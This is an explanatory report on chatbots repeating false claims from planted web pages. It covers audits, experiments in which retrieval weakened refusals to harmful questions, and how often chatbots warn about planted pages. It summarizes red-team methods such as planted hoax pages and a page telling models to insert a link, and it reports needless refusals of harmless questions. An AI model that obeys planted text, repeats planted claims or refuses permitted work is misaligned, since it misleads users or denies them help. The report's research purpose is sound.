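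Averaging the months gives a steadier comparison. Between the six audits from 2024 and the five from 2025, non-responses fell from 23.6% to 8.1%, while false answers rose from 26.3% to 28.5% and debunks from 50.1% to 63.4%. Excluding the unusually bad December 2024 audit, false answers rose by 5 points instead of 2. Either way, a rise in debunks accounted for most of the fall in non-responses. As a share of the answers given, false answers did not rise, averaging 34% in 2024 (31% without December) and 31% in 2025.

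The August 2025 rate also looks high compared with later figures. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) puts the rate for 11 chatbots at just over 28%, about the average for 2025. NewsGuard tested the same services again in May 2026, but its public summary gives no overall rate. Chatbots debunked about three-quarters of the claims in NPR's July 2026 test, but that test had no malign prompts.

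NewsGuard now offers its own AI answer service and promotes it by saying that leading models spread false claims 35% of the time on average. That figure is the average across chatbots for a single month. The average across the eleven audits in the table is 27%.

### What else changed between the two audits?

NewsGuard chooses new false claims for each monthly audit, typically ten, and asks chatbots about each one in three ways. With ten claims, each accounts for a tenth of the month's answers, so one that every chatbot repeats every time can add up to 10 points to the overall rate of false answers.

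Ten chatbots give a total of 30 answers about each claim. If answers about the same claim have a correlation of 0.3, the formula given earlier for repeated answers on one topic makes 300 answers equivalent to about 31 independent ones. The margin of error on the difference between the two Augusts would then be about 22 points, more than the 17-point rise. The true correlation could be lower, but the choice of claims could plausibly explain a large part of the rise.

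NewsGuard's own reports link monthly swings to the claims and events in the news. NewsGuard's *September 2024 -- AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2024) attributes that month's better results partly to prominent claims that many websites had already debunked. Talbot and Olson blame the June 2025 result on a rush of breaking news, including the war between Israel and Iran. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) suggests that the rate then dropped because there were fewer such events. In August, false answers rose by 15 percentage points while non-responses fell by only 5, so the fall in non-responses can explain at most 5 points of the rise.

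The companies also changed their models and their rules. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that developers had trained most of the 2024 chatbots to decline most questions about news and politics. They later made the chatbots respond more often and gave them web access. A company could have made either change without the other, so the fall in non-responses doesn't show the effect of search alone.

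Perplexity is a useful check because it was built around web search from the start. According to The Decoder, it debunked every false claim in August 2024 but repeated 47% a year later. It already had search and had declined nothing in 2024, so neither adding search nor declining less can explain the change. New claims, a different model or changes in its search results are more likely causes. Claude's rate of repeating false claims stayed at 10% and Mistral's at 37%. Gemini's rose from 7% to 17%, but with 30 questions per chatbot that is a rise from two false answers to five, which could easily be chance.

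### What happens when researchers switch retrieval on?

A cleaner test compares the same model with and without retrieved text. Researchers have mostly run it with harmful requests rather than false news.

*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested 11 models on 5,592 harmful questions. Each model answered each question once from memory and once with five paragraphs from English Wikipedia and an instruction to use only those. An automated judge classified the answers as safe or unsafe. Eight models gave markedly more unsafe answers with the paragraphs. Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and it rose in all 16 risk categories, including misinformation.

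Harmful paragraphs explain only a small part of this. Only 5.3% of the retrieved sets contained a harmful answer to the question, and Llama-3-8B still gave unsafe answers 7.9% of the time when it received a safe set. In some cases the models added knowledge of their own, despite the instruction. In others they used a document for the opposite of its purpose, such as using a text on how to counter climate change denial to write a speech promoting denial. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most robust model, with 0.3% unsafe answers from memory and 0.7% with safe paragraphs.

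Retrieved text can also cause needless refusals: Gemma-7B declined 22% of harmless questions even though the paragraphs contained the answers.

*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested five small models without retrieval, with Wikipedia, and with the open web. On one set of harmful requests, GPT-4o-mini refused 96% without retrieval, 85% with Wikipedia, and 85% or 89% with the web, depending on the software that ran the searches. Qwen2.5-3B fell from 96% to 68% with Wikipedia and to 55% or 82% with the web. Every model refused less with retrieval than without it, but web access did not always reduce refusals more than Wikipedia did.

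The models' answers also became more stereotyped. On a bias test where 5 is the best score, GPT-4o-mini's score dropped from 4.28 to 3.54 with Wikipedia and to 3.37 or 3.13 with the web. Retrieval did not detectably change the safety of one model's answers to 250 harmless prompts. Adding instructions to consider ethics and safety usually reversed part of the decline.

Yu and colleagues also compared these models with "uncensored" versions, from which other developers had removed most of the ability to refuse. They conclude that a safety-trained model with retrieval often behaves worse than an uncensored one without it. This is true of some models on the bias tests, but on harmful requests the uncensored version refused less often than the safety-trained model with retrieval in every comparison.

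The size of the effect in current products is uncertain because most of the tested models are small or old. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes a similar comparison, run by the developer of Beam, a newer model. Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests in conversation, and search tools lowered the rate only slightly.

### Unwilling or unable?

A chatbot may decline because it objects to the request or because it lacks the information. NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* counts both as non-responses, giving as examples a chatbot that lacks enough context to judge and one that says it cannot answer. If search finds a page with the missing information, the chatbot no longer has that reason to decline, but the page shouldn't affect an objection to the request.

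In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) tried to separate these cases by asking five open models 346 harmful questions in four conditions: with no documents, with a Wikipedia article containing the answer, with related articles that lacked the answer, and with unrelated articles. The table shows how often each model gave the correct harmful information.

| Model | No documents | Article with the answer | Related articles | Unrelated articles |
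|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

An article containing the answer roughly tripled the rate for Gemma and raised it even more for the others. Safety training that seemed adequate without documents was often too weak to stop the models from repeating what the documents said. This matters for planted content because a page written to supply a particular claim also gives the model text to repeat.

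With unrelated articles, more of the refusals came from a lack of information. Phi-4 first refused on ethical grounds to answer a question about a method of causing fatal car accidents. When it was given articles on gardening, it replied that the documents didn't cover the subject. Both answers are harmless, but the second doesn't show that the model would refuse if it had an article that did cover the subject.

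The results for related articles partly conflict with An and colleagues' finding that safe documents are enough to weaken refusals. Three of the five models gave harmful answers no more often with related articles than with none, and Phi gave them slightly more often. Only Qwen became clearly more harmful, according to the majority of three automated judges, and even Qwen was hardly more likely to give the correct information. The studies used different models and questions, and the three judges agreed only moderately. Some of An and colleagues' "safe" paragraphs may also have contained useful parts of an answer.

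### Why might documents weaken a refusal?

An and colleagues suspect that safety training doesn't carry over to retrieval. Most of the training examples show a model refusing a bare question. With retrieval, the model receives the question along with several documents and an instruction to combine them. This looks like a summarizing task, so it may not trigger the refusals the model learned. That would explain why safe documents can have an effect, but the experiment didn't vary the training, so it can't confirm this.

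Long inputs might also dilute whatever in the question prompts a refusal. An and colleagues found that more paragraphs tended to produce more unsafe answers, while Yu and colleagues found that a single document caused most of the loss in safety and further ones added little. In Indira Saravanan and Fraser's test, the models behaved most safely with unrelated articles, so a long input is not enough to produce harmful answers. The test doesn't rule out that length weakens a model's objection to a request, because a model can answer safely by replying "the documents don't cover this" without objecting.

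Yu and colleagues suggest that instructions to search and answer may compete with the instruction to be safe. Their experiment can't separate the effect of these instructions from the effect of the documents, because turning on retrieval added both. A better comparison would give the model the same instructions but an empty search result.

Training can also make search models less likely to refuse. Developers often reward these models for useful answers, and a refusal earns nothing when the reward counts only correct answers. In *SafeSearch*, Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) found that search agents gave more harmful answers than the models they were built on, and that further training for usefulness made this worse. They then trained a seven-billion-parameter model on a reward that also counted safety and penalized unsafe search queries. Harmful output fell by more than 90%, and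 the agent answered ordinary questions about as well as one trained only to be useful. Search therefore doesn't have to weaken refusals, at least in a small model.

### Questions that have no answer

Chatbots often decline news questions because they lack evidence, so harmful requests are a poor substitute for NewsGuard's questions. Experiments with unanswerable questions are more comparable.

*HopRefusalBench* (2026) tests models with and without search on questions that require several linked facts, one of which is missing or faulty, so the model should decline. Search more often led models to answer questions they had correctly declined than to decline questions they had wrongly answered. Only one model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, improved overall, and search still overturned a fifth of its correct refusals. Some models gave fewer invented answers only because they kept searching without reaching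 a conclusion, so a drop doesn't always mean that a model has learned when to stop searching and decline.

An ordinary search tool encourages a model to answer because it nearly always returns something. In *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026), researchers let the tool report that it had found nothing suitable and explain why. With this change, two Qwen3 models and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined unanswerable questions about 3.4 times as often and invented 84% fewer answers. Their accuracy on answerable questions did not change.

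The same message had little effect on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, which answered from memory instead. For those models, the researchers recommend putting the instruction to decline in the system prompt. They also found that the more unanswerable questions a tool catches, the more answerable ones it wrongly blocks.

This remedy would work for a data void only while the void stayed empty. Once someone plants a page there, the search can return it, and the tool or the model has to assess whether it is reliable.

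## Does safety training make a model doubt planted claims?

When a search returns a planted page, the model can reject the page's claim, repeat it with a warning, or repeat it as fact. Developers want their models to judge sources and admit uncertainty. Chatbots attach warnings to some planted claims, but it is hard to tell how much of that caution comes from safety training.

### What developers ask of their models

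OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public document on how the company's models should behave, tells them to answer factual questions with evidence from reliable sources and to emphasize the positions with the strongest scientific support. If they aren't confident, they should look for more information, hedge, or explain that they can't give a confident answer. Anthropic's constitution, the equivalent document for Claude, asks Claude to be skeptical of unreliable websites. Anthropic also told NPR that Claude is designed to note when claims are disputed or sources conflict.

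These rules are much easier to follow for a vaccine than for Tarnwick, the invented board game. Nobody disputes the claim that Tarnwick has 43 pieces, and there is no scientific position on it. If the model searches for more information, it finds the planted page again. In a Model Spec example about the population of Paraguay, the approved answer comes from a web search, while an answer from memory breaks the rules because it is probably outdated. This is sensible for population figures, but it also encourages the model to favor a web page over its own memory.

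The rules are goals, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully meet them. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well models follow the Model Spec. Even a perfect score wouldn't show whether following the rules is enough to stop a planted claim from influencing an answer.

### Ignoring an order is easier than doubting a statement

The Model Spec is strictest about instructions. It gives web pages no authority by default, so a model should treat any instruction it finds on one as information, not as an order. In one example, a page contains an instruction for visiting language models to put a certain link in their answers, and the correct response leaves the link out. Anthropic's constitution has a similar rule.

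OpenAI places this rule at the "root" level, where neither users nor the businesses that build on its models can override it. The advice to express uncertainty is only a "guideline", which the context of a conversation can override. A rule's level determines who can change it, not how much training goes into it. But the levels fit the document's purpose, since its core is a framework for deciding which instructions apply, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*.

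This framework doesn't stop false statements, because they contain no instructions for the model to ignore. The pages that Guerra and colleagues planted contained no instructions to the model.

It is also harder to train a model to doubt false statements than to spot planted orders. A model can spot a planted order by comparing the page with the user's request, because the user never asked for the link. A developer can write thousands of such examples, each with a clear right answer. But nothing in the sentences "Tarnwick has 43 pieces" and "Tarnwick has 57 pieces" shows which is false. The model has to learn to rely on other evidence, such as who published the claim, whether independent sources agree and whether the claim fits what the model learned in training. In a data void, there is little such evidence.

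One example in the Model Spec falls between an order and an ordinary claim. A developer asks the model whether a blog comment is spam. The comment promotes a cryptocurrency and includes a statement, addressed to language models, that it is definitely not spam. The model should still answer that the comment is spam. The statement is false, but the rest of the comment makes its purpose obvious, while many planted pages contain no such clue.

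OpenAI also writes that "a random web page should not be trusted at all," but this is about following instructions on the page. If a model applied it to facts too, web search would be nearly useless.

### When should a model warn instead of declining?

OpenAI ranks five kinds of answer from best to worst:

confident and right > hedged and right > no answer > hedged and wrong > confident and wrong

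Under OpenAI's ranking, repeating a planted claim with a warning is better than stating it as fact but worse than not answering. NewsGuard's monthly audits counted a non-response as a failure, so a model that followed this ranking could lose points for not answering.

The ranking alone doesn't determine when a model should warn, because that depends on how much worse one outcome is than another. Suppose a developer scores the five outcomes 4, 3, 2, 1 and −4, and the model thinks that a claim has a probability *p* of being true. The expected scores are:

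- State the claim as fact: 4*p* − 4(1 − *p*) = 8*p* − 4
- State it with a warning: 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 1
- Decline: 2

The model does best if it declines when *p* is below 50%, warns when *p* is between 50% and 83%, and states the claim as fact when *p* is higher. If a confident error scored 0 instead of −4, warning would never be better than both declining and stating the claim as fact. A developer who penalizes confident errors too lightly could therefore train a model that hardly ever warns.

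But even a well-chosen penalty works only if the model's estimate of *p* is reasonable. If a professional-looking page with nothing to contradict it makes the model 90% confident in a false claim, the model will state the claim as fact, as it was trained to. So besides learning to express doubt, the model has to learn to be less confident when its only information on a subject comes from one unfamiliar page.

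Companies also have reasons to reduce warnings. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced unnecessary caveats and reflected user feedback. The Model Spec likewise rejects an answer that only dismisses a question as speculation. This is reasonable, because users would soon ignore warnings that appeared on everything. But a model can identify unnecessary caveats only if it can distinguish planted claims from true ones.

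In August 2026, OpenAI revised the Model Spec to clarify how models should handle false or unsupported premises. Guerra and colleagues tested the older GPT-5.2, so their results don't reflect that revision.

### How often do chatbots warn about planted pages?

Guerra and colleagues found a warning in 40 (26.8%) of the 149 answers that cited or used one of their planted pages. The table shows how this rate varied by chatbot and by the tone of the question.

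| Tone of the question | ChatGPT | Gemini | Sonar Pro | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 3 of 14 (21%) | 1 of 18 (6%) | 4 of 18 (22%) | 8 of 50 (16%) |
| Excited | 5 of 18 (28%) | 4 of 21 (19%) | 5 of 16 (31%) | 14 of 55 (25%) |
| Skeptical | 7 of 13 (54%) | 5 of 17 (29%) | 6 of 14 (43%) | 18 of 44 (41%) |
| All | 15 of 45 (33%) | 10 of 56 (18%) | 15 of 48 (31%) | 40 of 149 (27%) |

Skeptical questions barely changed how often the planted page appeared, but they led to more warnings. The researchers call the benefit weak because, even when the question was skeptical, most answers that drew on a planted page had no warning.

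The benefit looks larger as a share of all answers. Of the 168 answers collected in each tone, 42 of the neutral ones (25%) and 26 of the skeptical ones (15%) drew on a planted page without any warning, a drop of more than a third. Only six fewer answers drew on a planted page at all in the skeptical tone, so most of the improvement came from added warnings.

The differences between chatbots are less certain. The Wilson intervals are 29% to 77% for ChatGPT's 54% and 13% to 53% for Gemini's 29%. In the researchers' regression across all tones, Gemini's odds of giving a warning are about half the average, but the fitting method tends to understate uncertainty.

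The effect of tone is hard to reconcile with another of OpenAI's rules, which says that the factual parts of an answer should stay the same however the user phrases the question, so that models don't simply agree with users. The fact that only one unconfirmed page supports a claim doesn't depend on whether the user sounds doubtful. One could argue that the difference is justified because a skeptical user has asked for verification, but a user who suspects nothing needs the warning more. The numbers for ChatGPT are too small to establish that it treated the two kinds of user differently.

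### Does a warning mean that the model noticed something wrong?

The 26.8% includes both mild and strong warnings. ChatGPT-5.2 labeled the answers, and one of the researchers checked the labels. An answer counted as flagged if it had any hedge or reservation near the planted source, so a remark that a website isn't official counted as much as advice not to rely on it. A caveat far from the source might not have counted.

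We also can't tell from this figure whether the chatbots can distinguish planted pages from honest ones. The study used only planted pages, so we don't know how often the chatbots would warn about true pages on equally obscure subjects. If that rate were only 5%, the warnings would help readers decide which pages to distrust, but they wouldn't help if it were also 27%. An ideal chatbot might warn about both kinds of page, because readers should know when a claim rests on one page, even if the claim is true.

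Guerra and colleagues argue that hedging may be the best a model can do with an invented claim that contradicts nothing well established. The model can't refute the claim, but it can report that no other source supports it. For some real-world falsehoods, it can do better by tracing the claim to its origin. When NPR asked about the number of signatures on a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT noted that the reported figures seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. Unlike a general reminder to check important information, that gives the reader a specific reason for doubt.

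### Is a caveat in the sixth paragraph enough?

The Meta AI answer described earlier, about Ukrainian soldiers who had supposedly stayed in France illegally, first included a caveat in the sixth paragraph and repeated it at the end. Morgan Wack, the University of Zurich researcher, told NPR that such a caveat is better than none but doubted that it excuses a company if users first have to scroll through repeated disinformation.

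When a model is uncertain about a large part of an answer, OpenAI's Model Spec allows it to put a qualifier near that part or at the end. In one of the Spec's examples, a user asks why one company wants to buy another. The approved answer begins by attributing the reasons to reports, and mentions only at the end that neither company has confirmed anything.

Attributing a claim at the start can warn the reader, but only if the attribution is correct. Meta AI also began by attributing its claim, but to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. Naming a respected magazine made the false claim more believable, and the later caveat that no government had confirmed the figure did not correct the attribution.

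How much a caveat protects people depends on how many read it and how many heed it:

Readers protected = share who reach the caveat × share of those who heed it

Suppose, hypothetically, that half of the people who read a caveat heed it. A caveat in the sixth paragraph, which 30% of readers reach, would protect 15% of readers, while one in the opening, which 90% read, would protect 45%. Counting flagged answers would give both caveats equal weight. Guerra and colleagues also cite research in which people grew tired of generic warnings, which did little to correct false beliefs, so even a prominent caveat may not help much.

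Researchers could measure the effect by showing people the same answer with the caveat at the top, in the sixth paragraph or left out, and asking whether they believe the claim. Until someone does, audits should record the position and content of each warning. A late caveat gives careful readers some protection, but it shouldn't count the same as a rejection of the claim in the opening sentence.

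Users can also ask a chatbot to review the evidence and sources again. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, Bothell, told NPR that this usually gets him a better answer, though that is his experience and not a measured result. A second review would probably help most when good sources exist and the first answer neglected them. If the planted page is the only source, the chatbot may give a clearer warning but no correction.

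### Does safety training protect some subjects more than others?

The examples developers use in safety training probably concentrate on subjects where errors do harm, such as medicine, elections and well-known conspiracy theories. A model might therefore learn to be careful about those subjects but still repeat a planted claim about a board game or a new office product. If this hypothesis of uneven protection is right, chatbots could do well in audits of famous falsehoods and still be easy to mislead about ordinary or new subjects.

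Some unevenness in caution is intentional. OpenAI asks for more explicit warnings when a wrong answer could cause serious harm, so a false claim about a medicine should prompt more caution than one about Tarnwick.

The hypothesis also fits the low success of loaded questions in the controlled tests. Guerra and colleagues suggested safeguards as one possible explanation but did not test it. Further evidence is that the deep-research agents Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov tested recommended an invented roadside-assistance company far more readily than an invented cryptocurrency.

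Results for the individual conspiracy topics are more mixed. The page on 5G towers relocating people appeared in none of nine answers, while a page about companies basing their marketing budgets on how excited their teams were appeared in eight of nine. The hypothesis predicts this difference, but a page describing AI governance as a global control grid built by technology companies appeared in four of nine answers, as often as one about ride-hailing prices. Only four conspiracy topics had high-visibility pages, which is too few to determine whether the hypothesis is correct.

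The researchers' regressions also compare five broad subject areas. The table shows each area's odds relative to the average of all five, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Subject area | Odds that the planted page appeared | Odds of a warning if the answer cited or used it |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.85 (0.6–1.2) | 1.03 (0.5–2.1) |
| Politics | 1.08 (0.7–1.6) | 0.68 (0.3–1.5) |
| Law | 0.95 (0.6–1.4) | 2.95 (1.4–6.2) |
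| Business | 1.92 (0.9–4.2) | 1.35 (0.7–2.6) |
| Technology | 0.60 (0.4–0.9) | 0.36 (0.1–1.6) |

Planted pages on health and politics did not differ detectably from the average in how often they appeared or drew warnings. If safety training protected sensitive subjects, we would expect these pages to appear less often or draw more warnings. Pages on legal subjects did draw more warnings, but they appeared about as often as the rest.

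Loaded questions didn't reliably draw more warnings either. Their odds of a warning were 1.6 times the average (interval 0.8 to 3.2). Invented details about news events had about twice the average odds, even though they were the easiest claims to plant.

These results count against a simple version of the hypothesis, but two features of the study could hide a real effect. The researchers chose harmless claims, so their health pages may not have resembled the dangerous medical advice that safety training covers. They were also able to look for warnings only in answers that drew on a planted page. If a model's safeguards kept the most alarming claims out of its answers, the remaining claims would be milder and the warning rate would look ordinary.

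There are also explanations that don't involve safety training. Fact-checkers have written about 5G conspiracy theories for years, so a search on the subject is likely to find good pages. The model will also have learned about these theories in its main training. Both factors could also explain the higher rejection rate for fact-checked claims described earlier. The chatbot's system prompt could also add caution.

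### How could researchers test this?

The direct test is to compare the same model before and after safety training. Yu and colleagues came close when they compared safety-trained models with "uncensored" versions, but they measured refusals and bias, not whether the models doubted false claims. Schuster and colleagues trained a small model to discount repeated copies of a claim, but this wasn't ordinary safety training.

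A better test would start with an open model that has finished its main training but has had no chat or safety training. Such a model only continues text and wouldn't give warnings the way a chatbot does, so the researchers would train two copies on the same ordinary conversations and add safety examples for only one. They would then give both copies the same questions and passages. Because they would supply the passages themselves, differences in search results couldn't affect the outcome, and they wouldn't have to publish anything false.

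The hypothesis combines two ideas, that safety training protects sensitive subjects and that it protects familiar ones. The test should separate them with four kinds of claim:

| | Familiar subject | New subject |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | A false side effect of the measles vaccine | The safety of an invented supplement |
| Dull | A standard piano with 90 keys | Tarnwick's 43 pieces |

If the copy with safety training rejects the claims about the vaccine and the supplement more often than the copy without it, the subject's sensitivity matters. If it does so for the vaccine and the piano but not for the two new subjects, familiarity matters. If both copies reject the vaccine claim equally often, the protection comes from the model's main training.

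The researchers would also need passages that deserve to be believed, such as ones that several independent sources support. Otherwise a model that warned about everything would get a perfect score. They could calculate:

Discernment = warning rate on planted passages − warning rate on well-supported passages

Suppose safety training raises the warning rate for planted passages about supplements from 20% to 60%, and for well-supported ones from 10% to 45%. Warnings about planted passages have tripled, but discernment, the gap between the two rates, has risen only from 10 to 15 percentage points. The model has mostly become more cautious about supplements in general.

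Each of the four groups would need dozens of topics, because results vary so much between them. The researchers should also count refusals separately from warnings, and repeat the test with neutral and skeptical questions. Testing an open model would show what safety training can do, but the results might not apply to ChatGPT or Claude. The companies that make those chatbots keep earlier versions of their models and could run the same comparison on them.

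## Why does repeating a test give a different result?

After the BBC reported Thomas Germain's hot-dog hoax, other people tried it and got at least three different results. The Donut's *It's surprisingly easy to 'hack' the leading AI chatbots* (2026), a newsletter item dated February 24, says the hoax still worked on Google's AI Overviews. When Gizmodo asked Google which tech journalists can eat the most hot dogs, the AI Overview named nobody. Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, tried to replace Germain as champion with an article that ranked her first. Germain said in the Scientific American interview that the chatbot replied that he was still the champion.

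These results don't contradict each other, because the testers asked at different times and in different words, and the BBC story had changed what a search could find. A repeat can fail because the first result was a fluke, because a company has fixed the problem, or because the second test measured something else.

### News coverage becomes a source

Hot-dog eating among tech journalists stopped being a data void once people wrote about the hoax. Germain thinks Notopoulos failed mainly because several pages supported his claim by then: his own, a few blog posts, and the BBC article, which repeated the ranking while explaining that it was false. His explanation is plausible but untested. The chatbot's search may not have found her page. Germain also wasn't sure whether the chatbot was Google's or ChatGPT.

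Coverage of a hoax can also lead chatbots to correct their answers. After Gizmodo prodded it, Google's AI Overview described a "misinformation case" involving a fictional hot-dog champion. ChatGPT eventually mentioned Germain's title but dismissed it as coming from one misleading or humorous source, and linked to his page and several follow-ups. A coder who only searched this answer for Germain's name would count it as a success for the hoax, even though the answer debunks it.

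Something similar happened in 2024, when Google's AI Overviews recommended adding glue to pizza. According to Fortune (2024), The Verge reported that Google later gave the same advice and cited a Business Insider article about the original mistake.

Testers can avoid this problem by using a new topic. Google still repeated Germain's other invention, a claim about hula-hooping traffic officers, when his interviewer tested it after the BBC story. But results vary so much between obscure topics that a fair repeat needs many new ones.

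### Companies fix the questions they hear about

After NPR's test, Bing stopped producing AI summaries for the questions it had failed, which could make a repeat test misleading. Suppose Bing had shown 14 summaries and eight had failed. Without those eight, a second test would cover six summaries and find no failures. The failure rate would fall from 57% to zero, although no summary had improved. Users may well be better off without the bad summaries, but a report should count the missing ones separately.

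Fixes can also arrive in the middle of a test. DuckDuckGo told NPR that it asks users to flag answers and fixes them "continuously."

Gizmodo concluded that the companies had noticed the hot-dog hoax. But an outside tester can't easily tell whether a company deliberately corrected the answer or the chatbot's search found the new coverage. To check how far an improvement extends, a tester can reword the original question and try new topics.

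### Pages take time to appear and disappear

Google indexed Guerra and colleagues' high- and medium-visibility pages within 48 hours, but the team saw no sign that AI companies' crawlers had found the high-visibility ones until ten days after launch. Someone who questioned a chatbot on day 2 might have recorded a failure for a page that succeeded on day 25, when the researchers collected their final answers. The delay varies widely, since Germain's page worked within a day.

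A test can also be run too late to measure what it was meant to. Liu and colleagues found that links to deleted pages can persist for days. Guerra and colleagues have taken their pages offline, so asking their published questions today wouldn't repeat the experiment.

### Models and search indexes change without notice

Most of the day-to-day difference in answers seems to come from chance rather than from updates to the model or the search index.

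In *Don't Measure Once*, Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026) asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode 32 German-language questions over about 45 days. Between consecutive days, the sources overlapped by an average of 34% to 42%, depending on the subject. The researchers then asked each question up to ten times and compared answers no more than 24 hours apart, finding an overlap of 32% to 43%. The similar figures suggest that daily updates don't cause most of the variation, though the comparison is rough because the second set of figures leaves out answers without links.

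The result doesn't rule out larger changes over months. Guerra and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, and OpenAI had released newer models before their paper came out. A repeat on today's ChatGPT would test a different model even if the tester copied every other detail.

### The app and the developer interface can disagree

Researchers often collect answers through an API, the interface that developers use, because it is easier to automate than a website. Guerra and colleagues wanted to study what ordinary users see, so they checked whether the API's answers matched the website's. They matched for Gemini and Perplexity but not for ChatGPT, so the team collected ChatGPT's answers from its website. Schulte and colleagues limited their analysis to a period when they had used only the apps, because mixing app and API data would have made ChatGPT's results inconsistent.

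One likely reason for such differences is that an app and an API can use different system prompts. Even within the app, a repeated test may miss a planted page because the chatbot didn't search the web. In Schulte and colleagues' same-day test, 57.8% of ChatGPT's answers had no links, which the researchers attribute to ChatGPT searching only when asked certain questions.

### Place, device, account and memory

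The user's location usually makes little difference to a chatbot's answers. Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026), in *Ask Again*, sent 200 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity from Germany and the United States, asking each one 50 times per chatbot in each country. For about one question in six, though, changing the country made a substantial difference on at least one chatbot. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) found that location barely changed the sources of AI Overviews, while changing the type of device, which testers rarely report, had a larger effect.

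The effect of a personal account is less clear. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues collected answers without logging in, which makes a test easier to repeat, but the results may not match what a regular user with saved memories sees. Earlier comparisons of Chinese and English answers showed that language also matters, and NPR asked its questions only in English.

### Small changes in wording change the search

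*How Generative AI Disrupts Search* also tested cosmetic edits that didn't change a query's meaning. The edited queries returned different sources, and the more the sources changed, the more the text of the AI Overview tended to change.

The wording of a question can greatly change the answer, as Gizmodo's exchange with ChatGPT shows. Asked for the best hot-dog-eating tech reporter, ChatGPT said it had no data and invented a ranking led by the journalist Kara Swisher. It mentioned Germain only when Gizmodo pressed it for real information. A tester who stopped after the first question would have concluded that the hoax page had no influence. The invented ranking also confirms that ChatGPT would name a champion without using anyone's page.

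Not every edit has a large effect. When Guerra and colleagues added a sentence asking the chatbots to look for newer discussions, the planted page appeared in 34% of answers instead of 31%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

### The same question, minutes later

Even if a tester keeps all of this constant, the answers vary. Over four days in July 2026, Busch-Geertsema and colleagues collected 60,000 answers to questions that call for a list. Two answers from the same chatbot to the same question had different first items 32% of the time. This matters for a hoax like Germain's, which was meant to put one name at the top.

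The researchers also scored how similar two lists were, from 0 to 1, giving more weight to the top items. Two lists from the same chatbot scored 0.69 on average, and lists from two different chatbots scored 0.18 lower. When asked for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka, ChatGPT and Gemini put Kambala first every time, while Perplexity never listed it. So failing to reproduce a result on a different chatbot is weak evidence against the original result.

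Differences in the search explain only part of the variation. Even when two ChatGPT answers used the same search query and cited the same websites, their lists still differed, with an average similarity of 0.82. The model may have worded its answer differently each time or read pages it didn't cite.

A chatbot can also change its verdict when a question is repeated. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) repeated questions that allow only a yes, a no or a mixed answer, and one system, GPT-Search, changed its verdict on 15% to 22% of them. In an audit of false claims, a change like that could mean that a chatbot debunks a claim in one run and repeats it in the next.

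Studies differ on which chatbot is the most consistent. The table shows the average overlap between the sources of repeated answers, as reported by Schulte and colleagues and in *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026).

| Chatbot | *Don't Measure Once* | *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0.51 | about 0.30 |
| Perplexity | 0.28 | about 0.50 |
| ChatGPT (SearchGPT in the second study) | 0.23 | about 0.40 |

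Gemini was the most consistent in one study and the least consistent in the other. The studies used different questions, so both rankings could be right, but a tester can't assume that a chatbot's published consistency applies to a new set of questions.

The choice of questions can also make a chatbot look more consistent than it is. In Busch-Geertsema and colleagues' study, questions the researchers wrote themselves got more stable answers than questions from existing collections. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of AI search on Reddit, found that sources retrieved from small communities were considerably less reproducible than those from large ones. Most tests of planted content use obscure topics, so their results may also be less reproducible.

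### How often will chance produce a contradiction?

Suppose a marker appears in a fraction *p* of a chatbot's answers, and a tester asks *n* times. If the answers are independent:

Chance of never seeing the marker = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the marker appears in 10% of answers, a tester who collects 20 answers has a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of never seeing it. The tester needs 29 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The table gives the same figures for other rates.

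| True rate | Chance that 20 answers all miss the marker | Answers needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 299 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
| 30% | 0.1% | 9 |

Suppose two reporters test the same chatbot on the same day, and each answer has a 10% chance of containing the marker. If each reporter asks 20 times, there is a 21% chance that one sees the marker and the other doesn't, in which case they would publish opposite conclusions about the same unchanged chatbot. If each asks only five times, the chance rises to 48%.

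Schulte and colleagues recommend at least seven or eight runs per question for companies that monitor how often chatbots mention their brands. That may be enough for a common brand, but a marker that appears in 10% of answers would be absent from all eight runs 43% of the time. Eight runs can also be too few to establish which item a chatbot usually names first. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found that eight answers nearly always identified the usual first item when it led the runner-up by at least 40 percentage points. When the lead was 10 points or less, eight answers identified it only about half the time, and 25 answers did so about 60% of the time.

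The same arithmetic applies to claims that a company has fixed a problem. If a marker used to appear in 10% of answers, 20 answers without it are weak evidence of a fix, because that would happen 12% of the time even without a fix.

### Why 504 answers are not 504 separate facts

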